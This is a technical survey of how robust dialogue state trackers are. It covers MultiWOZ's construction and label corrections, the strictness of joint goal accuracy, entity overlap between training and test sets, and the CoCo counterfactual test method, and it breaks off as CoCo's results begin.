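# Robustness of task-oriented dialogue systems to adversarial user inputs: what MultiWOZ measures and what it misses

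## Dialogue state tracking and what counts as an adversarial user input

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a user to complete a defined task, such as booking a table, finding a train or changing an order. Unlike an open-ended chatbot, it has a definite standard of success. A table booking, for example, must be for the right number of people at the right time. Companies want these systems largely because they reduce the cost of customer support.

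Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) released *MultiWOZ*, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations between people playing a tourist and people playing a travel clerk. Researchers have since compared systems mainly on this collection, usually by how often a model records exactly what the tourist has asked for. But the tourists cooperated and typed their requests, while other users mumble, change their minds mid-sentence, or phrase ordinary requests unusually. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that accuracy on held-out examples often overestimates how well language software performs, because those examples share the biases of the training data. In this field, robustness means how well a system keeps working when the user's side of the conversation changes.

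### From utterance to reply

The classical design works in four steps. A tracker reads the user's latest message and updates the dialogue state, which is the record of everything the user has asked for so far. The system queries a database with that record. A policy uses the state and the search results to decide whether to offer something, ask a question or make the booking. A generator then puts the decision into words. The survey *Do you follow me?* (Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre, 2022) also describes a separate language-understanding component that labels each utterance with an intent and its details before the tracker runs. Spoken systems add speech recognition at the start and speech synthesis at the end.

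The state consists of slots, which are fields the task needs, such as restaurant-area, and their values, such as centre. Tracking scores cover the user's requirements, such as an area, a price range or a party of four, but not the information the user asks for, such as a phone number. *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the task with 30 slots: ten for hotels, seven for restaurants, six for trains, four for taxis and three for attractions.

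*CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates dialogue state tracking with two turns of a restaurant booking. The user first asks for a restaurant in the centre, then for British food and a table at 18:00. Suppose the system then offers the Old Mill. In a third turn, added here, the user accepts it, asks for a table for four and changes the time to 19:00.

| Turn | What the turn added | Accumulated state |
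|---|---|---|
| 1 | area = centre | area = centre |
| 2 | food = British; time = 18:00 | area = centre; food = British; time = 18:00 |
| 3 | name = Old Mill; people = 4; time = 19:00 | area = centre; food = British; name = Old Mill; people = 4; time = 19:00 |

A tracker can handle the third turn correctly and still hold a wrong accumulated state if it missed "centre" two turns earlier. In the third turn, it has to replace the old time with the new one and take the restaurant's name from the system's offer, since the user only said yes to it. Five of the seven restaurant slots now have values. Of the other two, the price range no longer matters but the day does, so a sensible policy asks for the day next.

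Many newer systems keep no such record. A general language model reads the conversation and calls a tool, which means it sends a structured request to another program. The agent in *The Behavior Gap* (2025) had tools such as FindRestaurants and BookRestaurant. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studies models that write database queries directly from the dialogue history. The task is the same (the booking must be for 19:00, not 18:00), but there is no intermediate record to inspect.

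### Joint goal accuracy and why it is strict

Joint goal accuracy (JGA) is the share of turns at which the whole predicted state is right:

$$\mathrm{JGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{B}_t = B_t\right]$$

N is the number of turns in the test, B_t is the reference state after turn t, and B̂_t is the state the tracker predicts. The bracket equals 1 if the two states match exactly and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong, missing or extra value gives the whole turn a score of 0.

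Suppose a tracker gets each of 30 slots right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 30 are right at a given turn is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. At 95% per slot, it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. A three-point loss per slot therefore lowers JGA by about 33 points, so a large drop in JGA under altered input can come from a small loss of accuracy on each slot.

In *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) re-ran ten trackers, one of which, SOM-DST, had a slot accuracy of 97.35%. If its errors were independent, its joint goal accuracy (JGA) would be about 45%. The measured figure was 52%, so the errors cluster on the same turns. Assuming independence still gives a fairly close estimate, and it explains how a tracker can get almost every individual slot right and have a JGA of only 55%, which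 was near the best reported in 2020.

A slot accuracy of 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because most slots are empty at most turns. Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, calculate that a tracker which never predicts anything would score about 81% on MultiWOZ, so on average fewer than six of the 30 slots are filled. An error rate of 2% over 30 slots is 0.6 errors per turn, or about a tenth of the number of filled slots.

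JGA is also strict because a mistake in one turn can carry over to later turns. The tracker in *TripPy* (Heck et al., 2020) updates a slot if it detects a value for it and otherwise leaves the slot unchanged, so a value missed in the first turn stays missing until the user repeats it. Trackers that rebuild the state from the whole conversation may recover, but the words that misled them are still in the input. In a six-turn dialogue, a single uncorrected mistake gives a JGA of zero if it occurs in the first turn and 83% if it occurs in the last.

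Dey and colleagues work through a real six-turn example in which SOM-DST's output stops matching the reference at the third turn and never matches it again, so its JGA is 33%, while its slot accuracy is 94%. At the third turn, the user asks for a room for four people, for two nights from Wednesday. The reference state also lists the hotel's area and star rating, which the system had mentioned but the user had not requested. The tracker left them out, and many people would say that was correct.

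Kim and colleagues examined 999 test dialogues with SOM-DST. Of these, 642 ended in a wrong state, and the first error usually came near the beginning. The state became correct again at some point before the end in only 59 of the 642.

Several researchers have proposed more lenient scores. Dey and colleagues give partial credit to a turn whose only errors are inherited from earlier turns. The credit grows with distance from the original error and equals 1 − e^(−λd), where d is the number of turns since that error and λ sets the leniency. With λ at 0.5, the six-turn example's score rises from 33% to 46%. The researchers then asked 11 people to judge whether the tracking in 100 conversations was satisfactory. The correlation with those judgements was 0.33 for JGA and 0.37 for the new score, so the gain is small and neither score is a good substitute for human judgement. *Granular Change Accuracy*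 (2024) proposes another replacement, but still lists JGA among the two most widely used metrics. There is a decent argument for keeping JGA, since a booking with one wrong field is a wrong booking, but it doesn't measure how wrong a tracker is.

Some robustness experiments don't use JGA. *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) scores the understanding of single utterances with F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model extracted is correct) and recall (how much of what was there the model extracted). The third turn of the restaurant booking contains a name, a party size and a time. A model that extracts two of these correctly and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for an F1 of 0.8. JGA gives the same turn zero, and gives zero to every later turn until the missing value is filled in. A ten-point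 fall in F1 therefore doesn't represent the same amount of damage as a ten-point fall in JGA.

Task success measures the outcome of a conversation rather than the accuracy of the dialogue state. On MultiWOZ it usually means two rates. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues, 2020) defines the inform rate as how often the system offers a correct entity, such as a suitable restaurant, and the success rate as how often it also supplies everything the user asked to know. The paper's system had a success rate of about 70% and a joint goal accuracy of about 56%, on slightly different versions of the data. Either score can be high when the other is low. A system whose tracker misses "centre" may still find a central restaurant by luck, and a system with a perfect state still fails if its policy books the wrong evening. Jacqmin and colleagues report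 one comparison in which systems with dedicated trackers completed fewer tasks than systems that combined language understanding with hand-written update rules.

They also note that most studies test trackers in isolation. These tests use recorded conversations, so the user carries on as though the system had understood, even when it hasn't. A live user might say "no, in the centre" and rescue the booking, or might get annoyed and write something harder to parse. JGA computed on recordings doesn't measure the effect of either response.

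### Copying, generating and prompting

The trackers in later experiments come in three designs, and they have different opportunities to fail.

TripPy fills slots by copying values. For each slot, a small classifier chooses among five options: there is no value in this turn, the user doesn't care, the value is a span of the user's own words, the value is something the system just offered, or the value is already in another slot. In the restaurant booking, "four" is a span and the Old Mill comes from the system's offer. If the user then wanted a taxi to the restaurant, the destination would come from the restaurant-name slot. Because TripPy needs no list of permitted values, it can record a restaurant that never appeared in training, but the words must be there to copy.

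Generating trackers write the value out. TRADE, the model of Wu and colleagues, does this separately for each of the 30 slots, word by word. At each step it mixes a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary with a distribution over the words of the dialogue:

$$P_{\text{final}} = p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}} + (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\,P_{\text{history}}$$

The model also learns to set the weight p_gen. SimpleTOD, by Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, goes further and uses one small language model for everything. It writes the complete state as text, receives the database results, and then writes the action and the reply. A generator can turn "the middle of town" into "centre", which pure copying cannot do. It can also write things nobody said, and Heck and colleagues object that generators tend to produce invalid values by repeating or dropping words.

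On MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected release of the data, TRADE reached a JGA of 45.6%, TripPy 55.3% and SimpleTOD 55.8%. These figures are from 2019 and 2020 and no longer show what current systems can do, but they matter here because much of the robustness work tested these three models.

Prompting requires no training on the benchmark. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) gives a general language model a description of the task, definitions of the slots and the conversation so far, and asks it for the state. A prompted model has had less opportunity to learn how MultiWOZ's users talk, which should help when a user talks differently. It has also had less opportunity to learn the annotators' habits, such as filling in a star rating that nobody requested, and this lowers its JGA. A low score on unaltered dialogues is therefore hard to interpret.

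### Four things that go by the name adversarial

*Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs, or changes to inputs, designed to confuse a model into inaccurate predictions, and its own experiments use misspellings and paraphrases. Read literally, this definition excludes much of the later work that is also called adversarial, because that work studies problems nobody designed, such as a bad telephone line.

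Natural variation and noise cover the ways ordinary people say the same thing differently or less cleanly. Liu and colleagues give the examples of a speech recogniser turning "for 3 people" into "free people" and a speaker asking for Liverpool, then correcting it to Cambridge in the same utterance.

A plausible new request is a clean utterance that asks for something the test set rarely contains. Li and colleagues give the example "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people", which is ordinary except that MultiWOZ's users seldom give the cuisine and the party size in one message. Li and colleagues say they want realistic scenarios, not intentionally adversarial ones, so it would be fairer to call this a test of generalisation.

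Some adversarial inputs come from an automated search for wordings that make a model fail. For example, a program might try many fluent ways to ask for a cheap hotel and keep the ones that lead the tracker to record the wrong price. *PromptAttack* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of search and needs only the tracker's output, not its internal parameters. Only inputs found this way fit the 2017 definition without broadening it.

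Other users are sincere but difficult. They want to book a table, but they first tell a story about their sister's birthday, or send half a sentence, or ask for a service the system doesn't have. These difficulties arise over the course of a conversation, so researchers usually test for them with a user simulator that can hold one, which these days is a language model playing the customer.

A user who tries to manipulate the system, for example to get a refund they aren't owed, poses a security problem, which is separate from whether the system understands its customers.

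Failure rates from these tests measure different things. If a set of noisy utterances resembles what users really produce, the error rate on it estimates how often the system will fail in use. An adversarial search keeps only the wordings that make the tracker fail, so its success rate depends on the search as much as on the tracker. A successful search shows that a fluent wording can break the model, but not how many customers will ever use that wording.

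### When an altered input is a fair test

Scoring a system on an altered input requires knowing the correct answer, and the simplest way to know it is to make a change that doesn't affect the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues call this an invariance test, in which a label-preserving perturbation should leave the output unchanged. One of their tests swaps place names in tweets to airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet is classed as positive or negative. The swaps changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases. The dialogue equivalent is to reword the request for British food at 18:00 and require exactly the same state.

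In a label-changing test, the correct answer changes in a known way. Ribeiro and colleagues call this a directional expectation test. For example, replacing "British" with "Chinese" in the second turn must change the food slot but not the area or the time.

Tests of invariance are not enough on their own, because a dialogue state tracker that attended only to the names of entities would do very well on paraphrases. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) separate two faults: over-sensitivity, where a harmless edit changes the output, and over-stability, where a meaningful edit doesn't. For example, "I want some coffee" and "I don't want some coffee" should not get the same reply. They tested a model that generates answers to technical-support questions, and scored its answers by F1 on the technical verbs they shared with the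 original reply. Paraphrasing the question lowered the score from 5.94 to 4.25, although it should have made no difference. The score was 6.06 when the question was negated, which should have changed the reply, so the model had both faults. Another model, built for a game in which two programs talk to find a shared database entry, seemed robust to everything, but replacing its partner's words with random ones showed that it attended only to the names of entities.

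The negation test specifies only what the answer must not be, which is a limitation for bookings. A label-changing test of a tracker has to supply the complete new state, and if the person or program writing the test gets that state wrong, a correct tracker is scored as wrong.

An altered input is valid if a competent person would still recover the intended goal from it. When a tracker fails on an invalid input, the fault is in the test rather than the tracker. "I to want go to Cambridge", one of the word swaps in Liu and colleagues, is clearly valid. Changing "a cheap hotel" to "a good-value hotel" probably isn't valid if the reference label is still "cheap", because reasonable people would disagree about whether the user still wants a cheap hotel.

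Liu and colleagues had people check 1,000 altered utterances of each type, and the annotators judged between 95% and 99% of them reasonable. That is a good rate, but the faulty utterances limit how small an effect the test can detect. If one in twenty is faulty, those utterances could account for all of a two-point drop in a model's score, but not a thirty-point drop. For the speech-recognition errors, the annotators judged whether the new text sounded like the old, not whether it meant the same, and the method allowed the correct answer to change along with the text. A model can therefore earn full marks for "lester" when the customer wanted Leicester. This is a reasonable test of reading a transcript, but it doesn't show whether the customer would get a ticket to the right place.

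## MultiWOZ: how the benchmark was made and what its test set measures

Most robustness tests of trackers alter MultiWOZ dialogues and reuse their labels. If the original label for a turn is wrong, the label for the altered turn is usually wrong too, so the reliability of these tests depends on how MultiWOZ was labeled.

### Two crowd workers and a written goal

Budzianowski and colleagues used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person plays the part of the computer. A program created each goal by sampling requirements from a database, then turned it into written instructions. One goal is to book a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday, and then a table for the same group at 18:30 at a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area. A crowd worker playing the tourist saw the instructions a few at a time and typed messages that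 followed them. Another worker, the wizard, played the clerk. The wizard entered the tourist's requirements in a web form that searched the database, then wrote a reply from the results.

The contents of that form became the dialogue-state labels, so nobody had to annotate the states afterwards. But wizards filled in the form while serving a customer, and they had little reason to enter anything the search didn't need.

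In all, 1,249 workers produced 10,438 dialogues. These cover seven domains (hotels, restaurants, attractions, trains, taxis, the police and a hospital), and 7,032 involve more than one. A random split put 8,438 dialogues in the training set, 1,000 in the development set, which researchers use to tune their models, and 1,000 in the test set. The 30 slots used to test trackers do not cover the police or the hospital.

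The procedure yields fluent and varied English, but it leaves out much of what customers do. The tourists had no real needs to meet, so they had little reason to lose patience or wander off the subject. When they changed their minds, they were often following instructions, such as to ask for British food if there was no Australasian restaurant. The wizard was a person who could generally understand them, so they rarely had to respond to the kind of misunderstanding a program might produce. Several workers could also contribute to one dialogue, each reading the history before taking over, so the person playing the tourist late in a dialogue might not be the one whose earlier question had gone unanswered.

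When cleaning the data, Budzianowski and colleagues also corrected or deleted very short utterances and dialogues, and their annotators could report confusing messages for correction. To make comparisons between models fair, they kept only fully successful conversations in the development and test sets. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means the clean test set contains no conversation in which the user gave up. The dialogues are also typed, and the tourists' messages average about 12 words, longer than people's spoken turns. Other researchers have since made spoken versions of the dialogues or turned MultiWOZ into a live environment where agents talk to simulated users.

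### Four rounds of corrections

The original release is version 2.0. For *MultiWOZ 2.1*, Eric, Goel and colleagues (2020) had new annotators go through the dialogues turn by turn, who changed over 32% of the state annotations, across 40% of the turns. Some wizards had entered a value a turn or more late. One had put "Thursday" in the slot for a train's departure time, and another had never recorded that the tourist had no price preference.

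The same researchers corrected 146 utterances, for example by changing "camgridge" to "cambridge". This helps trackers that copy values from the text. But customers make such typos, so the corrections also removed some of the little noise in the data.

All five trackers that Eric and colleagues tested did worse with the cleaner labels, and TRADE fell from 48.6% to 45.6%. Part of the reason seems to be the label "dontcare", which records that the user has no preference. The most common correction, made 6,279 times, added this label to an empty slot. One tracker wrongly left "dontcare" slots empty 331 times when trained and tested on the old labels, and 748 times on the new ones.

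*MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) reports label values with no basis in the conversation at 3,128 turns of version 2.1. In one dialogue the tourist asks for the hospital's address, and the label records a department, the acute medical assessment unit. In another the tourist wants a taxi that arrives in time for an 11:00 booking, and the label gives 10:45. The researchers changed the labelled dialogue state at 17.3% of user utterances, in 28.2% of the dialogues. Most of these changes list the different ways the speakers had phrased a value, so that a tracker gets credit for either "18:00" or "6pm". The researchers left typing errors in the utterances because they considered such errors inevitable in practice. The three trackers they tested scored about the same as on version 2.1.

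For *MultiWOZ 2.3*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2020) went back to version 2.1 and mainly corrected its dialogue acts, the labels for what an utterance does, such as informing or requesting. They carried these corrections over to the dialogue states, filling 20,639 empty values and changing 11,649 but emptying only 221. They also added 3,340 labels that link phrases like "the same area as the hotel" to the value they refer to. TripPy's JGA rose from 55.3% on version 2.1 to 63.0% on 2.3.

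Version 2.4 also starts from 2.1. In *MultiWOZ 2.4*, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) spent a month relabelling the development and test sets themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. They changed the state labels in 40% of test turns and 64% of test dialogues. They left the training set unchanged, partly to encourage methods that cope with noisy labels. Five computer science students then compared the old and new labels in 50 dialogues. They judged the new label better for around 20% of turns and the old one better for about 1%.

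Between versions 2.1 and 2.4, 40% of turns differ, but only 2.1% of individual slot values do. Most slots are empty, and a wizard's early mistake carries over to later turns, as a tracker's does.

Ye and colleagues list the scores of TRADE and of SUMBT, a tracker that picks each value from a fixed list of candidates, on every version:

| Version | What changed | TRADE, JGA | SUMBT, JGA |
|---|---|---|---|
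| 2.0 | wizards' original labels | 48.62% | 48.81% |
| 2.1 | new labels throughout, 146 utterances corrected | 45.60% | 49.01% |
| 2.2 | 2.1 with several accepted phrasings per value | 46.60% | 49.70% |
| 2.3 | 2.1 with dialogue acts and states made consistent | 49.20% | 52.90% |
| 2.4 | 2.1 with new development and test labels | 55.05% | 61.86% |

The last step, from 2.1 to 2.4, is the most informative because the training data stayed the same. TRADE itself hardly changed, and almost all of its nine-point gain comes from scoring similar output against more accurate labels.

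There is no fixed way to convert scores between versions. Among the eight trackers Ye and colleagues tested, the gain from version 2.1 to 2.4 ranges from 5.4 points for SimpleTOD to 17.3 for STAR, a tracker that models how slots depend on one another. The ranking also changes, with SimpleTOD half a point ahead of SOM-DST on 2.1 but nearly ten points behind it on 2.4.

Scores on the same version are not always comparable either. SimpleTOD's developers cleaned some noisy test labels before scoring, and TripPy's developers built a table of equivalent values. SimpleTOD's published JGA on version 2.1 is 55.8%, but Ye and colleagues report 51.75%. A difference of two or three points between trackers from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

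### Inconsistent labels

All four corrections deal mostly with labels that contradict their own dialogue. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) looks instead at whether similar dialogues have similar labels. In both dialogues of one pair, the tourist asks for architecture in the centre, the wizard suggests All Saints Church, and the tourist asks a follow-up question about it. Only one of the two labels includes the church's name. A tracker can't learn from such examples when to include the name, because the wizards weren't following a rule.

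They added the missing values to the test set by hand, then wrote pattern-matching rules to do the same for the training and development sets. This changed 71.5% of the test dialogues and 74.2% of the training dialogues. In a manual check of 100 changed and 100 unchanged dialogues, the result was right for 97 of the changed ones and 96 of the unchanged ones. Most of the added values came from the wizard's replies, which fits how the labels were made, since a wizard who had just named the church had no need to type it into a search form.

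After retraining on the corrected labels, TRADE rose from 45.6% on version 2.2 to 55.2%, SimpleTOD from 53.6% to 62.1%, and a fine-tuned version of BART, a general text-generation model, from 56.0% to 67.4%. Qian and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of 7–10%, by which they mean percentage points; the relative gains were 16–21%. The paper names version 2.2 as the comparison, but the stated range fits the gains over version 2.1 (7.4 to 10.8 points) a little better than those over version 2.2 (8.5 to 11.4 points).

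The retrained trackers had both better training labels and better test labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Version 2.4 comes closer to separating them because it keeps the old training labels, so its gains of 5 to 17 points come almost entirely from scoring against better test labels.

The researchers who corrected the labels did not all agree on what a correct label is. In one dialogue, the wizard mentions that the Broughton House Gallery is a museum in the centre, and the user, who never asked for the centre, says it sounds good and requests the phone number. Ye and colleagues removed "centre" from the state in version 2.4 because the user had not required it. Qian and colleagues generally added such details when they were missing. A tracker that records the area here is therefore wrong on version 2.4 and probably right on Qian and colleagues' version. Scores rose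 after both sets of corrections, so a rise is evidence that the labels have become more predictable, but not necessarily that they better reflect what the user wanted.

Some turns may have no single right answer. Ye and colleagues give the example of a tourist who writes that the hotel doesn't need to have internet. This could mean the tourist wants a hotel without internet, or doesn't care. "I am looking for a hotel with 4 stars" may or may not rule out guest houses.

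### From 15.8% to the best current scores

The original 2018 paper reported JGA only for the restaurant domain, where it was 80.9%. The task was much harder over all the domains, where Li and colleagues put the best accuracy at 15.8% in 2018 and 55.7% in 2020. The 2020 figure matches SimpleTOD's published score on version 2.1, but only version 2.0 existed in 2018, so the two figures use different labels. A rise of 40 points is far too large for the change in labels to explain, and trackers clearly improved a lot.

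What happened next is less clear, because the version matters more as scores approach the limit that the labels allow. A tracker that output the version 2.4 label at every test turn would have a JGA of only about 60% on version 2.1, because about 40% of the labels differ between the two versions. Several trackers from 2020 and 2021 scored close to that.

*Correctable-DST* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2022) trained a tracker on states with deliberately inserted and deleted values, so that it would learn to repair its own earlier mistakes. Its JGA was 68.24% on version 2.1 and 81.27% on version 2.4. To reach 68% on the older labels, it must have matched them on at least 8% of turns where the corrected label is different. The 8% is rough, because some of those differences are only in spelling, and standard preparation scripts partly remove them. Still, part of a high score on version 2.1 comes from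 predicting the wizards' mistakes.

These are the main results on version 2.4:

| Tracker | Year | JGA on version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 2019 | 55.05% |
| SOM-DST | 2020 | 66.78% |
| STAR | 2021 | 73.62% |
| Correctable-DST | 2022 | 81.27% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2025 | 83.20% |
| LDRA | 2025 | 89.35% |
| DKF-DST | 2026 | 77.3% |

The highest figure comes from *Beyond More Context* (2025), which describes a method named LDRA. For each new message, LDRA retrieves similar labelled examples, picks a set that varies in both wording and label, and puts them in a language model's prompt. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning brings the JGA to 89.35%.

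LDRA's overall score of 89% calls for some caution because it is higher than all five of its domain scores, which run from 68% for hotels to 84% for taxis. JGA is so strict that the overall score should normally be near the lowest domain score or below it, as it is for STAR on version 2.4 (69% for hotels, 74% overall). LDRA's domain scores may come from a harder test, since the same breakdown gives TRADE 15% on hotels against 55% overall. Even so, the mismatch makes LDRA's 89% less reliable than Correctable-DST's 81%.

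Newer papers do not always compare their results with the best earlier one. In *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking*, Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) report 77.3% for DKF-DST, higher than every other tracker in their comparison. They leave out Correctable-DST, although two of them had worked on it. *GEM* (2026) reports 65.19% on version 2.2 as an advance on the state of the art, but Correctable-DST had reached 70.30% on that version four years earlier.

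Scores for prompted language models vary even more. The best one in *GEM* reaches 38.43% on version 2.2, while *Beyond More Context* reports 64.30% for GPT-4o on version 2.0 and 83.20% on version 2.4. The 19-point gap between GPT-4o's two scores comes from the labels. But version 2.0 has the worst labels, and GPT-4o still scores about 26 points higher on it than the best prompted model in *GEM* does on version 2.2, so the choice of model and prompt must matter a great deal.

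### Familiar names in familiar combinations

Label errors mostly make trackers look worse than they are, but the overlap in slot values between the test and training sets makes them look better. Li and colleagues examined seven slots that hold names and places, such as hotel-name and train-destination, and found that between 94.5% and 99.6% of their values in the development and test sets also occur in the training set.

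User messages in the test set also combine details in much the same way as those in the training set. Among training messages that give the size of a restaurant party, 38.8% also give the day and 2.1% the type of food. In the test set, the figures are 36.9% and 1.6%. One would expect this from a random split of dialogues that all began with the same goal generator and database.

Whether the overlap is a flaw depends on what the score is for. A booking service for Cambridge would know the city's hotels, and the training labels of version 2.1 contain only 89 different hotel names, some of them variants of one another. For that service, a test full of known hotels is realistic. But restaurants open and close, and researchers use MultiWOZ to choose between methods that are supposed to work in any city. For that purpose the test set has a serious gap, because a tracker that only recognises names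 from training can score as well as one that reads them from the message. Li and colleagues then built a test around new values and new combinations.

Some values are also far more common than others. Qian and colleagues found that Cambridge is the destination in about half of the train dialogues, although there are 13 possible destinations. They measured this kind of imbalance with normalised entropy:

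$$\frac{H_1}{H_0} = \sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i \log_R \frac{1}{r_i}$$

R is the number of possible values for a slot, and r_i is the share of cases that have value i. The result is 1 if all values are equally common and 0 if only one ever occurs. The day and party-size slots score 0.999 for hotels, probably because the goal generator picked these values evenly. The train destination scores 0.753, which looks fairly balanced even though Cambridge accounts for about half of the cases. A second measure, which uses only the most common value, shows this imbalance better. It gives log₁₃(1/0.5) ≈ 0.27, where an even spread would give 1. The hotel internet slot is even more lopsided, with the value "yes" 10,023 times, "no" 326 times and "free" 9 times.

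Because of this, a tracker that misses what a tourist said about internet and answers "yes" anyway will nearly always be right. The same kind of guessing can also cause errors. In one example from Qian and colleagues, the user gives only a day of travel. SimpleTOD correctly records Wednesday but adds Cambridge as the destination, which nobody has mentioned.

### Replacing the names

To test how much trackers depend on familiar names, Qian and colleagues replaced the values in the test set with values that never occur in training. The new values came from similar slots in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, another large collection of task-oriented conversations. For example, the Bridge Guest House became the Best Western of Long Beach. The rest of the conversation stayed the same, so the task is no harder for a person, who only has to write down a different name.

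BART's JGA fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. The paper calls this a 29% drop, again meaning percentage points. The tracker got fewer than half as many turns right, a relative drop of 52%. The paper labels the 56.0% as a result on version 2.1, but elsewhere it gives BART 57.9% on that version and 56.0% on version 2.2, so the starting score is probably from 2.2. The two-point difference between versions is small compared with the 29-point drop.

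The errors suggest that memorization is a large part of the explanation. In one altered dialogue, the clerk recommends Hotel Kings Cross and the user accepts it, but BART records "a and b guest house", a name that appears nowhere in the conversation. Later in the same dialogue, it correctly copies the unfamiliar name of a cinema, so it can copy new names but doesn't do so reliably.

That dialogue also has an error in its reference state, which lists Saint John's College as an attraction though neither speaker mentions it. The name looks like a leftover from the original dialogue. A tracker that understood everything would still be marked wrong on this turn. If the replacement left many such names behind, part of the 29 points comes from labeling errors. The result also comes from a single tracker, and JGA magnifies the effect of each wrong name. It is good evidence that BART relied on names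 it had seen in training, but a poor estimate of how much it did.

### A clean score that is too low and too high

The same tracker has a JGA of 56% on the standard test set, 67% after the labels become more consistent, and 27% when the names are new. Label errors lower the clean score and overlap raises it, but these effects need not cancel out. They can differ in size, and they affect different turns and different trackers. TRADE and STAR lose different amounts to bad labels, and a tracker that copies from the text should lose less than BART when the names change.

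Label errors also distort the drops that robustness experiments measure. Take a simple case in which a share w of the turns have wrong labels, the tracker never matches a wrong label, and the alteration leaves the labels as they were. If the tracker's true accuracy falls from a to b, then

$$\text{measured drop} = (1-w)(a-b)$$

With 40% of labels wrong, a true fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% appears as a fall from 48% to 30%. The loss shrinks from 30 points to 18 because a turn already marked wrong can't lower the score further. The relative loss is 37.5% either way. This is an approximation, since real trackers match some wrong labels, but it is a reason to compare relative drops as well as point drops when experiments use different versions of the dataset.

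No such adjustment works for overlap, because its effect depends on what the experimenter changes. Replacing the names removes the advantage that overlap gives, but paraphrasing a request or adding noise around the names leaves most of it. For example, a tracker that recognises "Cambridge" wherever it appears can do well on reworded requests for a train to Cambridge without interpreting the new wording.

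## The CoCo experiment: new requests in old dialogues

MultiWOZ's test users mention familiar details in familiar combinations, so a tracker's score on the original test set is little evidence of how it would handle an ordinary request that those users did not make. In 2020, Li and colleagues tested this with a method they named CoCo, short for "controllable counterfactuals". They kept a recorded conversation up to the system's latest message, then replaced the user's reply with a different request that still made sense at that point. They wanted to see whether a tracker that handled the real request could also handle the invented one.

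CoCo generates the altered dialogues without using the tracker under test, so they don't target a particular model's weak points and can be used to test any tracker.

### Writing a new request

CoCo starts from the turn's goal, meaning the slots and values that the latest message added to the dialogue state. In the restaurant booking, the second message added British food and a time of 18:00. CoCo can alter this goal by removing a slot ("drop"), giving a slot a new value ("change"), or including a slot that the message didn't mention ("add"). One list supplies the possible values for each slot, and another determines which slots can appear together.

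Li and colleagues use this booking as their worked example. They drop the time, change the food from British to Chinese and add a party of two, so the new goal is food = Chinese and people = 2.

A small language model then writes a message to fit. Li and colleagues had trained it to reproduce MultiWOZ users' messages from the system's previous message and the turn's goal. In the example, the system has just said that it has many options and asked for a preference. The model offers three candidates:

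| Candidate, in short | Fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a table at a Chinese restaurant | omits the party size | rejected |
| a Chinese restaurant for 2 people at 18:00 | adds a time | rejected |
| a table for 2 at a Chinese restaurant | none | kept |

The first candidate fails a simple text search, which checks that every value in the goal appears in the message. The second fails a classifier that predicts which slots a message mentions and rejects any candidate with a slot outside the goal. The second candidate's mistake is predictable because the generator was trained on MultiWOZ messages, where the size of a restaurant party appears with the time more often than with any other slot.

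The last step works out the correct dialogue state. If B_t is the original state after turn t, L_t the original goal of that turn and L̂_t the new goal, then

$$\hat{B}_t = (B_t \setminus L_t) \cup \hat{L}_t$$

with the new goal taking precedence wherever both parts have a value for the same slot. The original state was area = centre, food = British and time = 18:00. Taking away the old goal leaves area = centre, and adding the new one gives area = centre, food = Chinese and people = 2. A tracker must produce exactly this.

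The rule can produce a wrong label, but only when the original user revised an earlier value. Suppose the user asked for 18:00 in one turn and changed it to 19:00 in the next. If CoCo drops the time from the second message, the user has still asked for 18:00, but subtracting the goal removes the time from the state altogether. A tracker that keeps 18:00 then gets no credit. Such cases are probably too rare to affect the main results.

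When no candidate passes both filters, a variant called CoCo+ uses value substitution, which keeps the original message and replaces only its values, for example changing "British food" to "Chinese food". It does not replace values that the system mentioned, because changing the system's recommendation could make the conversation incoherent.

*Controllable User Dialogue Act Augmentation for Dialogue State Tracking* (Lai, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reports a success rate of only 57% for CoCo. If the rate was similar on the test set, a large minority of the altered turns in CoCo+ came from the fallback and are old requests with new values, even in the version named after its rare slot combinations.

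### How far the scores fell

Li and colleagues trained TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy on MultiWOZ 2.1 and applied the same clean-up rules to the output of all three. These rules are why TRADE starts at 49.4% here instead of its usual 45.6%.

The CoCo paper first tested paraphrases made by translating messages into German and back. These lowered joint goal accuracy (JGA) by at most 2 points. The paraphrases were fairly mild because they had to keep the original values word for word, and later experiments give conflicting results on how harmless paraphrasing is.

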